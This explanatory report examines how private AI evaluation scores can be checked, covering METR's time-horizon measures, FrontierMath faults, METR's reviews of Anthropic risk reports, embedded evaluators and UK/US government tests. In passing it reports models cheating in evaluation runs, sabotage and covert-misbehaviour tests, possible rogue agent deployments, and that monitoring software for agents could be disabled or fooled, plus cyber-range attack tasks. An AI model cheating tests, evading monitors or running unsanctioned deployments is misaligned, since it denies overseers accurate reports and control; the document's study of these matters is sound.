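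METR compared its time estimates with measured times for the tasks that had both. About 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four, so a task rated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64. The longest estimates are also more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to be among them.

abstractapplic's account of how one estimate came about is not reassuring. Nobody had completed the task under METR's timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on hours reported by a tester whom the task's author had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. abstractapplic says they were honest, but METR's data lists the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

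METR tried to estimate how much this noise matters by adding more of it and extrapolating backwards. The method reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers any reduction from zero to 60 percent possible.

The measured times have a weakness too, because METR combines several people's times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to slow attempts. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that an ordinary average would be about 25 percent higher. Outsiders can't test the effect of this choice because the public data has only the combined time for each task.

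### Horizons beyond the end of the suite

None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. As a model's horizon approaches that limit, the model fails fewer and fewer tasks, and the shape of the fitted curve determines the estimated horizon.

For example, METR estimates Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies that $\beta$ is about 0.6. On that curve, the model would solve 37 percent of 30-hour tasks, and its success rate would fall to 10 percent only at roughly 480 hours. METR has no tasks of the lengths covered by most of the right-hand half of the curve.

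When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, which it had not actually done, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, and removing them made it steeper. A measure of ability should not fall when a model does better, but this one did because nothing constrained the curve at the long-task end.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Readers who had looked at the distribution could have predicted this, since they knew how few long tasks there were and how few of those had measured times.

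The mix of tasks also affects the trend. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. When METR switched suites, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 percent, though the models had not changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to chance, and concedes that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

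### What outside statisticians found

Two other reanalyses examined whether human time is a good stand-in for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They don't dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially.

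*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong analysis, compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time, including steady exponential growth, accelerating growth and growth that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa objected that the other shapes would fit models from before 2023 badly. The author added those models and still found little difference in fit.

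The same analysis measured how much tasks of equal human length differ in difficulty for models. One standard deviation corresponded to a factor of 4.7 in human time, so a 10-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for models is about as hard as a typical 47-minute task. A statistician who works with METR replied that part of this spread comes from errors in the estimated times, which the author had pooled with the measured ones. The spread still makes it risky to judge the withheld tasks by the released ones, because two tasks with the same time rating may differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

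### Random samples and chosen ones

METR's 34 public tasks are a large sample, at 15 percent of the suite, but METR did not choose them at random. They include every RE-Bench task and only one from SWAA.

Only a random sample supports a calculation about the withheld tasks. If the owner draws tasks at random, faulty ones will appear in the sample about as often as in the whole suite. If the owner picks the examples, they may be clearer, older, easier to explain or better checked than the rest, and nobody can say by how much. The choice needn't be dishonest, since anyone looking for a good illustration will naturally pass over a confusing task.

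Suppose a share $f$ of all tasks is faulty and the owner releases $n$ of them at random. If reviewers notice a fault with probability $d$, the chance that they find at least one is approximately

$$1-(1-fd)^n$$

FrontierMath has 12 public problems, and Epoch's audit found faults in 42 percent of the whole set. If the 12 were a random sample and reviewers noticed every fault, the chance of finding none would be $0.58^{12}$, or about 0.0015. Twelve problems would then have been enough to show that the set had faults long before the audit.

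But reviewers don't notice every fault. A wrong answer to a research-level problem looks like any other answer until someone solves the problem. If reviewers notice only one fault in ten, $fd$ is 0.042 and their chance of finding at least one in 12 problems is about 40 percent, so they would more likely report that all 12 looked fine. For a 95 percent chance, they would need to review 70 random problems instead of 6.

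If reviewers find no faults in 12 randomly chosen problems and are certain to notice any fault, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 22 percent of all the problems are faulty. If they notice only one fault in ten, the calculated limit rises to 220 percent, so they cannot rule out that every problem is faulty. A larger sample would help, as would checking each problem more carefully, for instance by paying a second specialist to solve it from scratch.

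One of the public problems, PLD1, was wrong, and Epoch AI corrected its statement on 23 January 2026. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the recorded answer was for the question its author had intended. The public set dates from February 2025, so the error went uncorrected for almost 11 months in a problem that anyone could read. This supports the low estimate of how many faults reviewers notice.

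Epoch describes the public set as "just for illustrative purposes", not as a random sample, so that one fault doesn't imply an error rate of 1 in 12 for the private problems. A random sample of 12 problems would have contained at most one fault only about 1.4 percent of the time. So either Epoch's examples were sounder than the rest, or more of them were faulty and nobody had noticed by January.

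METR could learn a good deal from releasing a random sample of its tasks. Ten tasks drawn at random from its original suite would have had a 98 percent chance of including at least one of the 55 that it later removed or redefined. A suite's owner could also prove that the draw was fair by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the numbered task list, which fixes the list without disclosing it, and then letting the next public lottery result determine which tasks to release. The drawback is that released tasks can no longer serve as secret ones, and Kwa says METR made as few tasks as it could because each is so expensive.

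### A European rule on random samples

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign the Code to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their model reports to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can ask for more. The rule covers the most capable models, those the law considers a possible source of "systemic risk".

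Signing the Code is voluntary, but it has a legal benefit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of these models to evaluate them.

Five samples are enough to catch a common and obvious fault. If 42 percent of an evaluation's items were faulty and the AI Office's staff noticed every fault, they would find at least one faulty item among five samples 93 percent of the time. If they noticed only one fault in ten, the figure would be 19 percent. Unlike a published example task, the samples include what the model wrote, so a reader can see whether it solved the problem, misread an ambiguous instruction or found a way around the grader. However, the rule gives the samples to the AI Office, not the public. It applies to developers' reports, so it doesn't oblige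 an independent evaluator such as METR to release anything.

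## METR's reviews of Anthropic: vetted readers of unpublished evidence

The EU's AI Office will read test items that the public can't see, and Anthropic has given METR similar access by private contract. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. For each review, Anthropic let METR read material withheld from the public. METR is therefore a vetted reviewer, and readers have to decide how much to trust its published opinions.

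The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes between outsiders who confirm a developer's own work and outsiders who test a model independently. METR does both. It measures time horizons independently, choosing the tasks and running the models itself. Its reviews of Anthropic mostly check the company's own work, and a review of that kind could in principle establish whether a score from a private suite is right. The May 2026 review is the best one to examine because Anthropic's evidence included scores from two private suites.

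### Two suites that could no longer rule anything out

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers whether the company's models could automate research and development. Anthropic fears that this could upset the balance of power between nations, or speed up AI progress so much that many other risks arrive at once. It rated the risk as very low because it believed that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to do all the work that research requires.

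In the first private suite, the model improves machine-learning code and trains small models. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of these tasks. The second suite covers research in machine learning and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its tasks come from training materials and from scaled-down versions of Anthropic researchers' projects. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, above Anthropic's "rule-out threshold" of 0.6, a number the suite's designer chose by judgement. Anthropic would have taken a score below it as evidence that the model could not match an entry-level researcher.

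Companies benefit from high scores when they launch a product, so readers usually suspect that private scores are inflated. In a safety report, the concern is that scores are too low, because low scores help the company argue that its model is safe. Poor elicitation, impossible tasks and wrong answer keys all lower scores, so the most common mistakes favour the company.

Opus 4.6 passed the threshold anyway, by 0.013. Anthropic's report gives the score without a margin of error or the number of tasks. If the model simply passes or fails each task, the standard error formula implies that a gap this small stands out from chance only when the number of tasks is at least

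$$n = 0.6 \times 0.4 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.013}\right)^2 \approx 5{,}500$$

Partial credit would reduce that number, but a suite of scaled-down research projects is very unlikely to come close to it, so the score can't establish which side of 0.6 the model is really on. Anthropic cautiously treated the threshold as passed and conceded that concrete evaluations were making its case harder to demonstrate. It then relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

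### What METR read

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a small team received an unpublished document containing an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring of the pace of progress, and the survey questions with details of how the company had followed up on the answers. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and staff replied with more information about how employees use Opus 4.6 and examples of its mistakes. The team also drew on material from a review it had finished a few days earlier.

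METR lists no tasks, answer keys or transcripts from either private suite among the things it received, and it reports no rerun. It does mention that Anthropic had shared some of the report's unpublished evidence with it in other collaborations, without specifying which. Some of METR's staff may therefore have seen part of the suites, but METR's published opinion doesn't cover them. It vouches for only two of the five summaries in Anthropic's table of evidence, saying that they were generally consistent with what it had learned in correspondence:

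| Anthropic's evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | What METR compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 45 hard problems | 21.24 solved on average | No comparison reported |
| Private suite 1 | At or near the maximum on most tasks | No comparison reported |
| Private suite 2 | 0.613 | No comparison reported |
| Survey of 16 staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold | The questions and summaries of the follow-ups |
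| Pace of improvement | Roughly steady, with low confidence | Some unpublished monitoring results |

The review therefore settles none of the seven doubts about a secret test for the two suites. METR had little reason to pursue them, because Anthropic was no longer relying on these scores. If some tasks were faulty and the true score was higher than 0.613, the suite would still have failed to rule out a dangerous ability. If contamination had inflated the score, the model would have been weaker than it looked, which would have made Anthropic's conclusion safer. A rerun would have mattered much more if the model had scored 0.58 and Anthropic had cited that as proof of safety.

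METR also says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold the suites and other unpublished evidence. It was not asked to comment on any specific redactions in this report.

### The missing answer in the survey

Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Because METR could read the questionnaire, it knew that the least alarming answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, so a unanimous result would not show that the risk was very low.

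The questionnaire's wording also suggested which answer Anthropic hoped for. Staff could see from its title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level of danger in Anthropic's safety policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that anyone can judge such things well, because of its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity.

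Five of the 16 participants had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people who had given the convenient answer. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) calls this a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some of them only after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

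The sample was so small that even one missing answer matters. Even if the 15 had been a random sample of staff, their agreement would be compatible with up to 18 percent of all staff disagreeing. Before the follow-ups, 5 of 16 had given a different answer, and the Wilson interval for that share runs from 14 to 56 percent. Anthropic's explanation that the five had misread the question or had second thoughts may well be right. METR saw no reason to expect that the company had put strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

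METR wrote two versions of the review. The original assesses the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey result and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it reports no issue with the presentation of the evidence. A reader who opened only the updated version could easily miss how much METR had originally found. METR recommends the original, partly because it assesses the report that METR received.

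In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It based its agreement on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, although that suite was also close to saturation, and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a whole field of research.

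METR also questioned whether the measurements addressed the right danger. Anthropic had tested for AI research ability and treated it as an early warning for other fields, such as biology or cybersecurity, without arguing for that link. It had also looked for full automation of research, but a model that ran every experiment might speed up AI progress enormously even if people still chose the topics. An outsider who reran both suites and got the same scores would not resolve these problems of construct validity.

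### What the sabotage reviews revealed about scores

METR's two earlier reviews concerned the risk of sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation uses that access to do serious damage on its own initiative. Test scores were only part of the evidence, but METR learned several things about them that readers could not have found out themselves.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements to confirm or deny. Several apply to almost any private score. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. A third was that no known ability depended on tools or settings that METR lacked. Anthropic filled in the checklist,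 but METR could publish only the statements, not Anthropic's answers.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had managed to interview one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. The method is good, but the sample is tiny. If three employees in ten knew enough to spot a particular false statement, METR would have a 30 percent chance of catching it with one interview and an 83 percent chance with five.

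METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one important claim. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which would make tests that depend on reading it less trustworthy. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and a company may not look for such mistakes until somebody asks.

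METR had to rely on Anthropic for other information, including estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into the newer model than the older one. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures. They were among the few redacted details that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers of the public report have to trust METR's judgment of them.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic later told METR in private correspondence that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about Opus 4.6, but slightly more inclined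 to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Readers learned about the problem because METR was able to mention it, but the review doesn't explain what went wrong or give a corrected score. METR also thought further training could raise the model's score above Anthropic's measurement, which casts doubt on the company's description of its result as an approximate upper bound. So there were reasons to think the published score overstated how well the model did on the test but was still too low to be an upper bound, and outsiders couldn't estimate either error.

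Another exchange shows that a reviewer can accept a private answer too easily. Anthropic withheld the result of a test called Subversion Strategy, which measures whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers never catch it, explaining that it had elicited the model badly and had no confidence in the result. METR objected that Anthropic should publish the score anyway, then dropped the objection when Anthropic privately confirmed that the score was low. But poor elicitation would itself produce a low score, so the confirmation was almost no evidence of how well the model could perform with a better prompt.

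METR also ran its own tests, which gave it evidence it could not have got by reading. While measuring time horizons, it found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 had cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 had. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and different methods of detecting cheating for the two models, but it contributed to METR's impression that Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour had missed things. METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some of its alignment tests and forbid anyone to tune models or training methods against them. An outside reviewer could then ask for the scores on this internal holdout set.

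### Who decides what the public may read

The terms of METR's access agreements changed noticeably within seven months:

| Publication | What the companies could do | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Check the text for confidential material | Nothing |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Request redactions or veto publication | One minor point, which METR reworded |
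| Automated R&D review, May 2026 | Request redactions or veto publication | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact their own unpublished information or withdraw, but not approve the report | Some supporting details |

In October 2025, METR had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks and leave the conclusions alone. The 2026 agreements for the two reviews of Anthropic gave the company a general right to block publication. Anthropic did not use it, even though METR's verdict on the survey was unflattering. As a safeguard, the agreements let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have known to ask why if a review had failed to appear. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

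Vetted reviewers can also judge what a company has left out of its own report, which partly makes up for the secrecy. The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions, and METR read the missing text. It agreed that publishing any of the passages would do Anthropic some harm and add little to the public's understanding, though it thought some information in one of them could be released with little harm. Another finding was that one passage had been labelled as both intellectual property and commercially sensitive, when only the second label was accurate. Readers still can't check the redacted claims, but METR's review makes it less likely that a redaction hides something that would overturn the report's conclusion.

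The most independent of the four publications is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR also ran its own evaluations. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could make public. METR then wrote the public report without giving any company the right to approve it. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

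METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. This was an independent test in the Frontier Model Forum's sense, and a company could not have produced the same result by choosing a favourable suite. If METR's tasks and Anthropic's suites give a similar impression of a model, a large error is less likely. But unlike a rerun, METR's test can't establish whether 0.613 was the right score on Anthropic's tasks.

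The new terms introduced a weakness by letting a company leave the project silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. Under the old terms, outsiders would have noticed a missing review if Anthropic had used its veto. Under the new ones, they cannot tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR found and withdrew, so the four that stayed may have had less to hide than any that left.

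METR acknowledges that companies had influence even without a veto, because it depends on good relations with them. This affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. METR objected to redactions only when the stakes seemed fairly high. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither fully defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which readers of test scores often want most.

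METR also limits which of its own staff can see confidential material. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material restricted to a closed group. These limits protect developers from leaks and make them more willing to share, but colleagues who might catch a reviewer's mistake may not be allowed to see the evidence. In the 2025 review, METR relaxed the restriction after a while so that the rest of its core staff could discuss the report.

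Money is less of a problem, at least directly. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. A developer can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it could decline to renew METR's access, which would leave METR with nothing to review.

### A private measure rated by Anthropic's own models

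Checking the two research suites would have become less useful within months anyway. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described its most concrete task-based evaluations as starting to saturate, according to the brokerage Webull's news page. The company still didn't believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident of this than before. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust had not done so and should next time.

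When tests stop distinguishing between models, companies can look at the work the models do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how far AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure was 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

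It is not clear whether anyone outside the company has checked them. The index is even harder to check than a private suite, because there is no answer key, and someone has to judge who led a piece of work. Suppose that the rating model recognises a share $s$ of the work that Claude really led, and wrongly credits Claude with a share $f$ of the rest. If the true share is $t$, the reported figure is

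$$r = s\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

If the rater recognises all of Claude's work but wrongly credits Claude with a tenth of everyone else's, $r = 0.26$ implies a true share of about 18 percent. If the rater never gives false credit but misses a fifth of Claude's work, the same $r$ implies about 33 percent. Modest rating errors could therefore move the result a long way in either direction.

The February index gives some reassurance because it was under 1 percent. If the same rater scored both months in the same way, it can't have been wrongly crediting Claude with a tenth of other people's work, or the February index would have been near 10 percent. False credit could explain much of the rise only if the rater wrongly credited Claude more often as the year went on. That could happen if Anthropic switched to a newer model for the ratings, or if Claude began to write more of the records on which the ratings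 depend.

A vetted reviewer could test this with fairly little work. It would draw a random sample of the rated work from both months, remove Claude's ratings and have people rate the work again. With 200 items from August, the margin of error on the share would be about 6 points, small enough to distinguish 26 percent from 10. The reviewer would also have to ask what counts as one item, because the share of tasks that Claude leads may differ greatly from its share of the hours or of the important decisions. But the work records would reveal much of what Anthropic is building, so the company would be unlikely to send them to a reviewer working from outside the company.

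### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to have independent observers evaluate the company's most powerful models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that his company would give outside evaluators similar access, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as a partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work.

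Unlike METR's reviewers, embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They will be able to observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. A METR researcher had already set a small precedent by spending several weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, which allowed tests that a document review would not. With modest effort, the researcher could disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

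This kind of access could settle all seven doubts about a private score. An embedded evaluator could read the tasks and the answer key, and find out whether the people who train the model had seen them. It could confirm which model took the test and in which harness. It could read the log of every run and count the attempts, whereas METR had to rely on a checklist for similar questions. It could also rerun the suite on the company's own machines, so the company wouldn't have to send the tasks elsewhere.

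It is uncertain whether Accenture will do any of this. Anthropic says Accenture's jobs include evaluating models, trying to provoke misbehaviour, assessing alignment and testing safeguards, but does not mention rerunning private suites. Anthropic also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. METR's experience suggests that reporting rules matter as much as access, because an evaluator who sees everything but needs permission to publish would add little to what readers know about a score.

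Accenture's funding also differs from METR's. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The letter sets three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings.

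A fixed fee from Anthropic would meet the third condition as written, though an evaluator that hopes for a renewed contract may still hesitate to embarrass its client. The second condition is harder for Accenture to meet because it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. It therefore has a commercial interest in whether they trust the technology, and possibly in whether they trust the products of the companies it evaluates. Financial auditors face the same conflict when they also sell consulting to the companies they audit.

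METR is in talks to take part in some of the embedded evaluation with its own funding, which would avoid the problem of the fee. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also dispute METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Personal ties are harder to measure than payments, and they will be common in a small field where evaluators and developers often know each other.

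Using several evaluators would reduce dependence on any one of them. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to announce others within weeks and that Accenture will also work with other developers. If two evaluators with different funders separately reran the same private suite and published their results, readers could compare the scores without seeing the tasks.

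## Pre-deployment testing by the UK and US government institutes

The UK and US governments each run an institute that tests some AI models before public release. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs a fee from the company it is testing, unlike Accenture, which will need one from Anthropic. But the institutes can test only what companies choose to show them, and in 2026 the White House reportedly tried to control which models the UK institute could see.

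The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities during pre-deployment tests, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

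The US institute has had three names. Under President Biden it was the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its main duties stayed roughly the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

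Developers also give the US institute access voluntarily. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, as MeriTalk reports, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover testing before and after release. They also let developers supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

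Safeguards can lower scores, because a model that refuses to write an attack fails the task even if it could have written one. Removing the safeguards reveals the underlying ability, but the institute is then deliberately testing something different from the product that customers get.

### The joint reports of 2024

Two technical reports from late 2024 explain in detail how such a test works. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1, this time without the safeguard tests.

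Each institute ran its own tests. The US institute relied on public benchmarks, such as Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The UK institute used 47 cybersecurity tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. In most of these tasks, the model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag, so a program can mark the result.

The models got ten attempts at each task, and the headline figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. UK experts graded their tasks by the skill a person would need to solve them. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience.

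| Tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK tasks, technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK tasks, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |

The institutes compared the new model with models that people could already use, including GPT-4o and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find out whether it would add to existing danger. They warned against reading the figures as a ranking, partly because in the November tests they had tuned their harness for the two Claude models.

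The results for o1 support that warning. It scored 10 points ahead of the best reference model on the US tasks and 11 points behind on the easier UK ones. Those gaps amount to only four tasks out of 40 and about three out of 29. A company could have cited a government figure either to advertise o1's hacking skills or to play them down.

The institutes took some care with elicitation. Staff first tried the tests on a separate development set, read the logs, and fixed prompts and environments before the full run. Some problems still turned up afterwards. In the Sonnet test, UK staff repaired a tool that kept timing out, added a missing hostname to the prompt, and manually gave credit where the model had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format. In the o1 test, staff went back to the development set after the full run and then ran everything again.

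These repairs were sensible because each fault would have made the model look weaker than it was. But a score depends on many small decisions like these, and nobody outside the institute can review the ones about private tasks.

The institutes had what they called "a limited period of access" to each model, but didn't give the number of days in their account of the method. They expected users with more time to find ways to get better performance. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. For both reasons, the scores are better evidence of the minimum the models could do than of the maximum.

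Testers with access to a company's model still have to rely on the company to tell them which model it is. The Sonnet report uses the name of the public version, but its disclaimer says that the institutes tested a pre-deployment version and that an updated version might give different results. The report also gives two release dates, 10 and 22 October. The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. The institutes adapted their harness to handle the tool problem and made no claims about other versions.

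### Which parts an outsider could repeat

The US institute published the share of successful attempts for every Cybench task. Anyone with the institute's bug fixes and harness could run the released Sonnet on the same public tasks and compare the results for each one. The institute also tested on MLAgentBench, a public set of machine-learning problems, but it dropped 4 of the 13 tasks and rewrote the instructions for the rest, so its scores aren't comparable with scores on the original.

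The institute was more thorough with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions. It ran the questions in the benchmark's original setup, without tools and with the option to abstain, and then again with its own setup. Sonnet did significantly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had a Python tool. The institute reported both versions, so readers can see how much the tool helped, which nobody could do for OpenAI's early FrontierMath scores.

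Outsiders can't repeat the UK's private tasks. The Sonnet report gives difficulty ratings and one-line descriptions for a few of them, such as poisoning a network's address records to redirect victims. The UK institute also tested the model on biology but chose not to publish those findings.

The UK institute also checked for contamination by comparing performance on public and private tasks, similar to Epoch's comparison of open and held-out problems. Performance was slightly lower on the private tasks, which the institute said "could be consistent with contamination". It called the comparison highly uncertain because the two groups contained different kinds of tasks and the people grading difficulty knew which tasks were public.

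The numbers were also too small. Sonnet solved about two thirds of the 47 tasks, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

$$\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.33 \times \left(\frac{1}{15}+\frac{1}{32}\right)} \approx 0.147$$

A gap would have to reach about 29 points to be distinguishable from chance. The institute could reasonably say that contamination did not explain its broad conclusion that the model was competent at beginners' tasks and weak at harder ones, but it could not rule out that familiarity with the public tasks had added several points.

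Government testers can also call on experts whom private testers would struggle to hire. In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the Cybench tasks were and what the results implied for real attacks. This kind of review is a good way to check whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. But when specialists base a judgment on classified knowledge, they can't publish their reasons.

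### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

By 2026 the UK institute had moved on to longer tests. It built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

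The institute did not release the range, but it described it more fully in a separate paper and published the number of attempts each model had at each token budget. It also reported that each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens and that the model was still improving near that limit. A larger budget would therefore probably have produced more than three successes.

The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI did not state in its post how long it had the model or whether Anthropic had disabled any of the model's refusals for the test.

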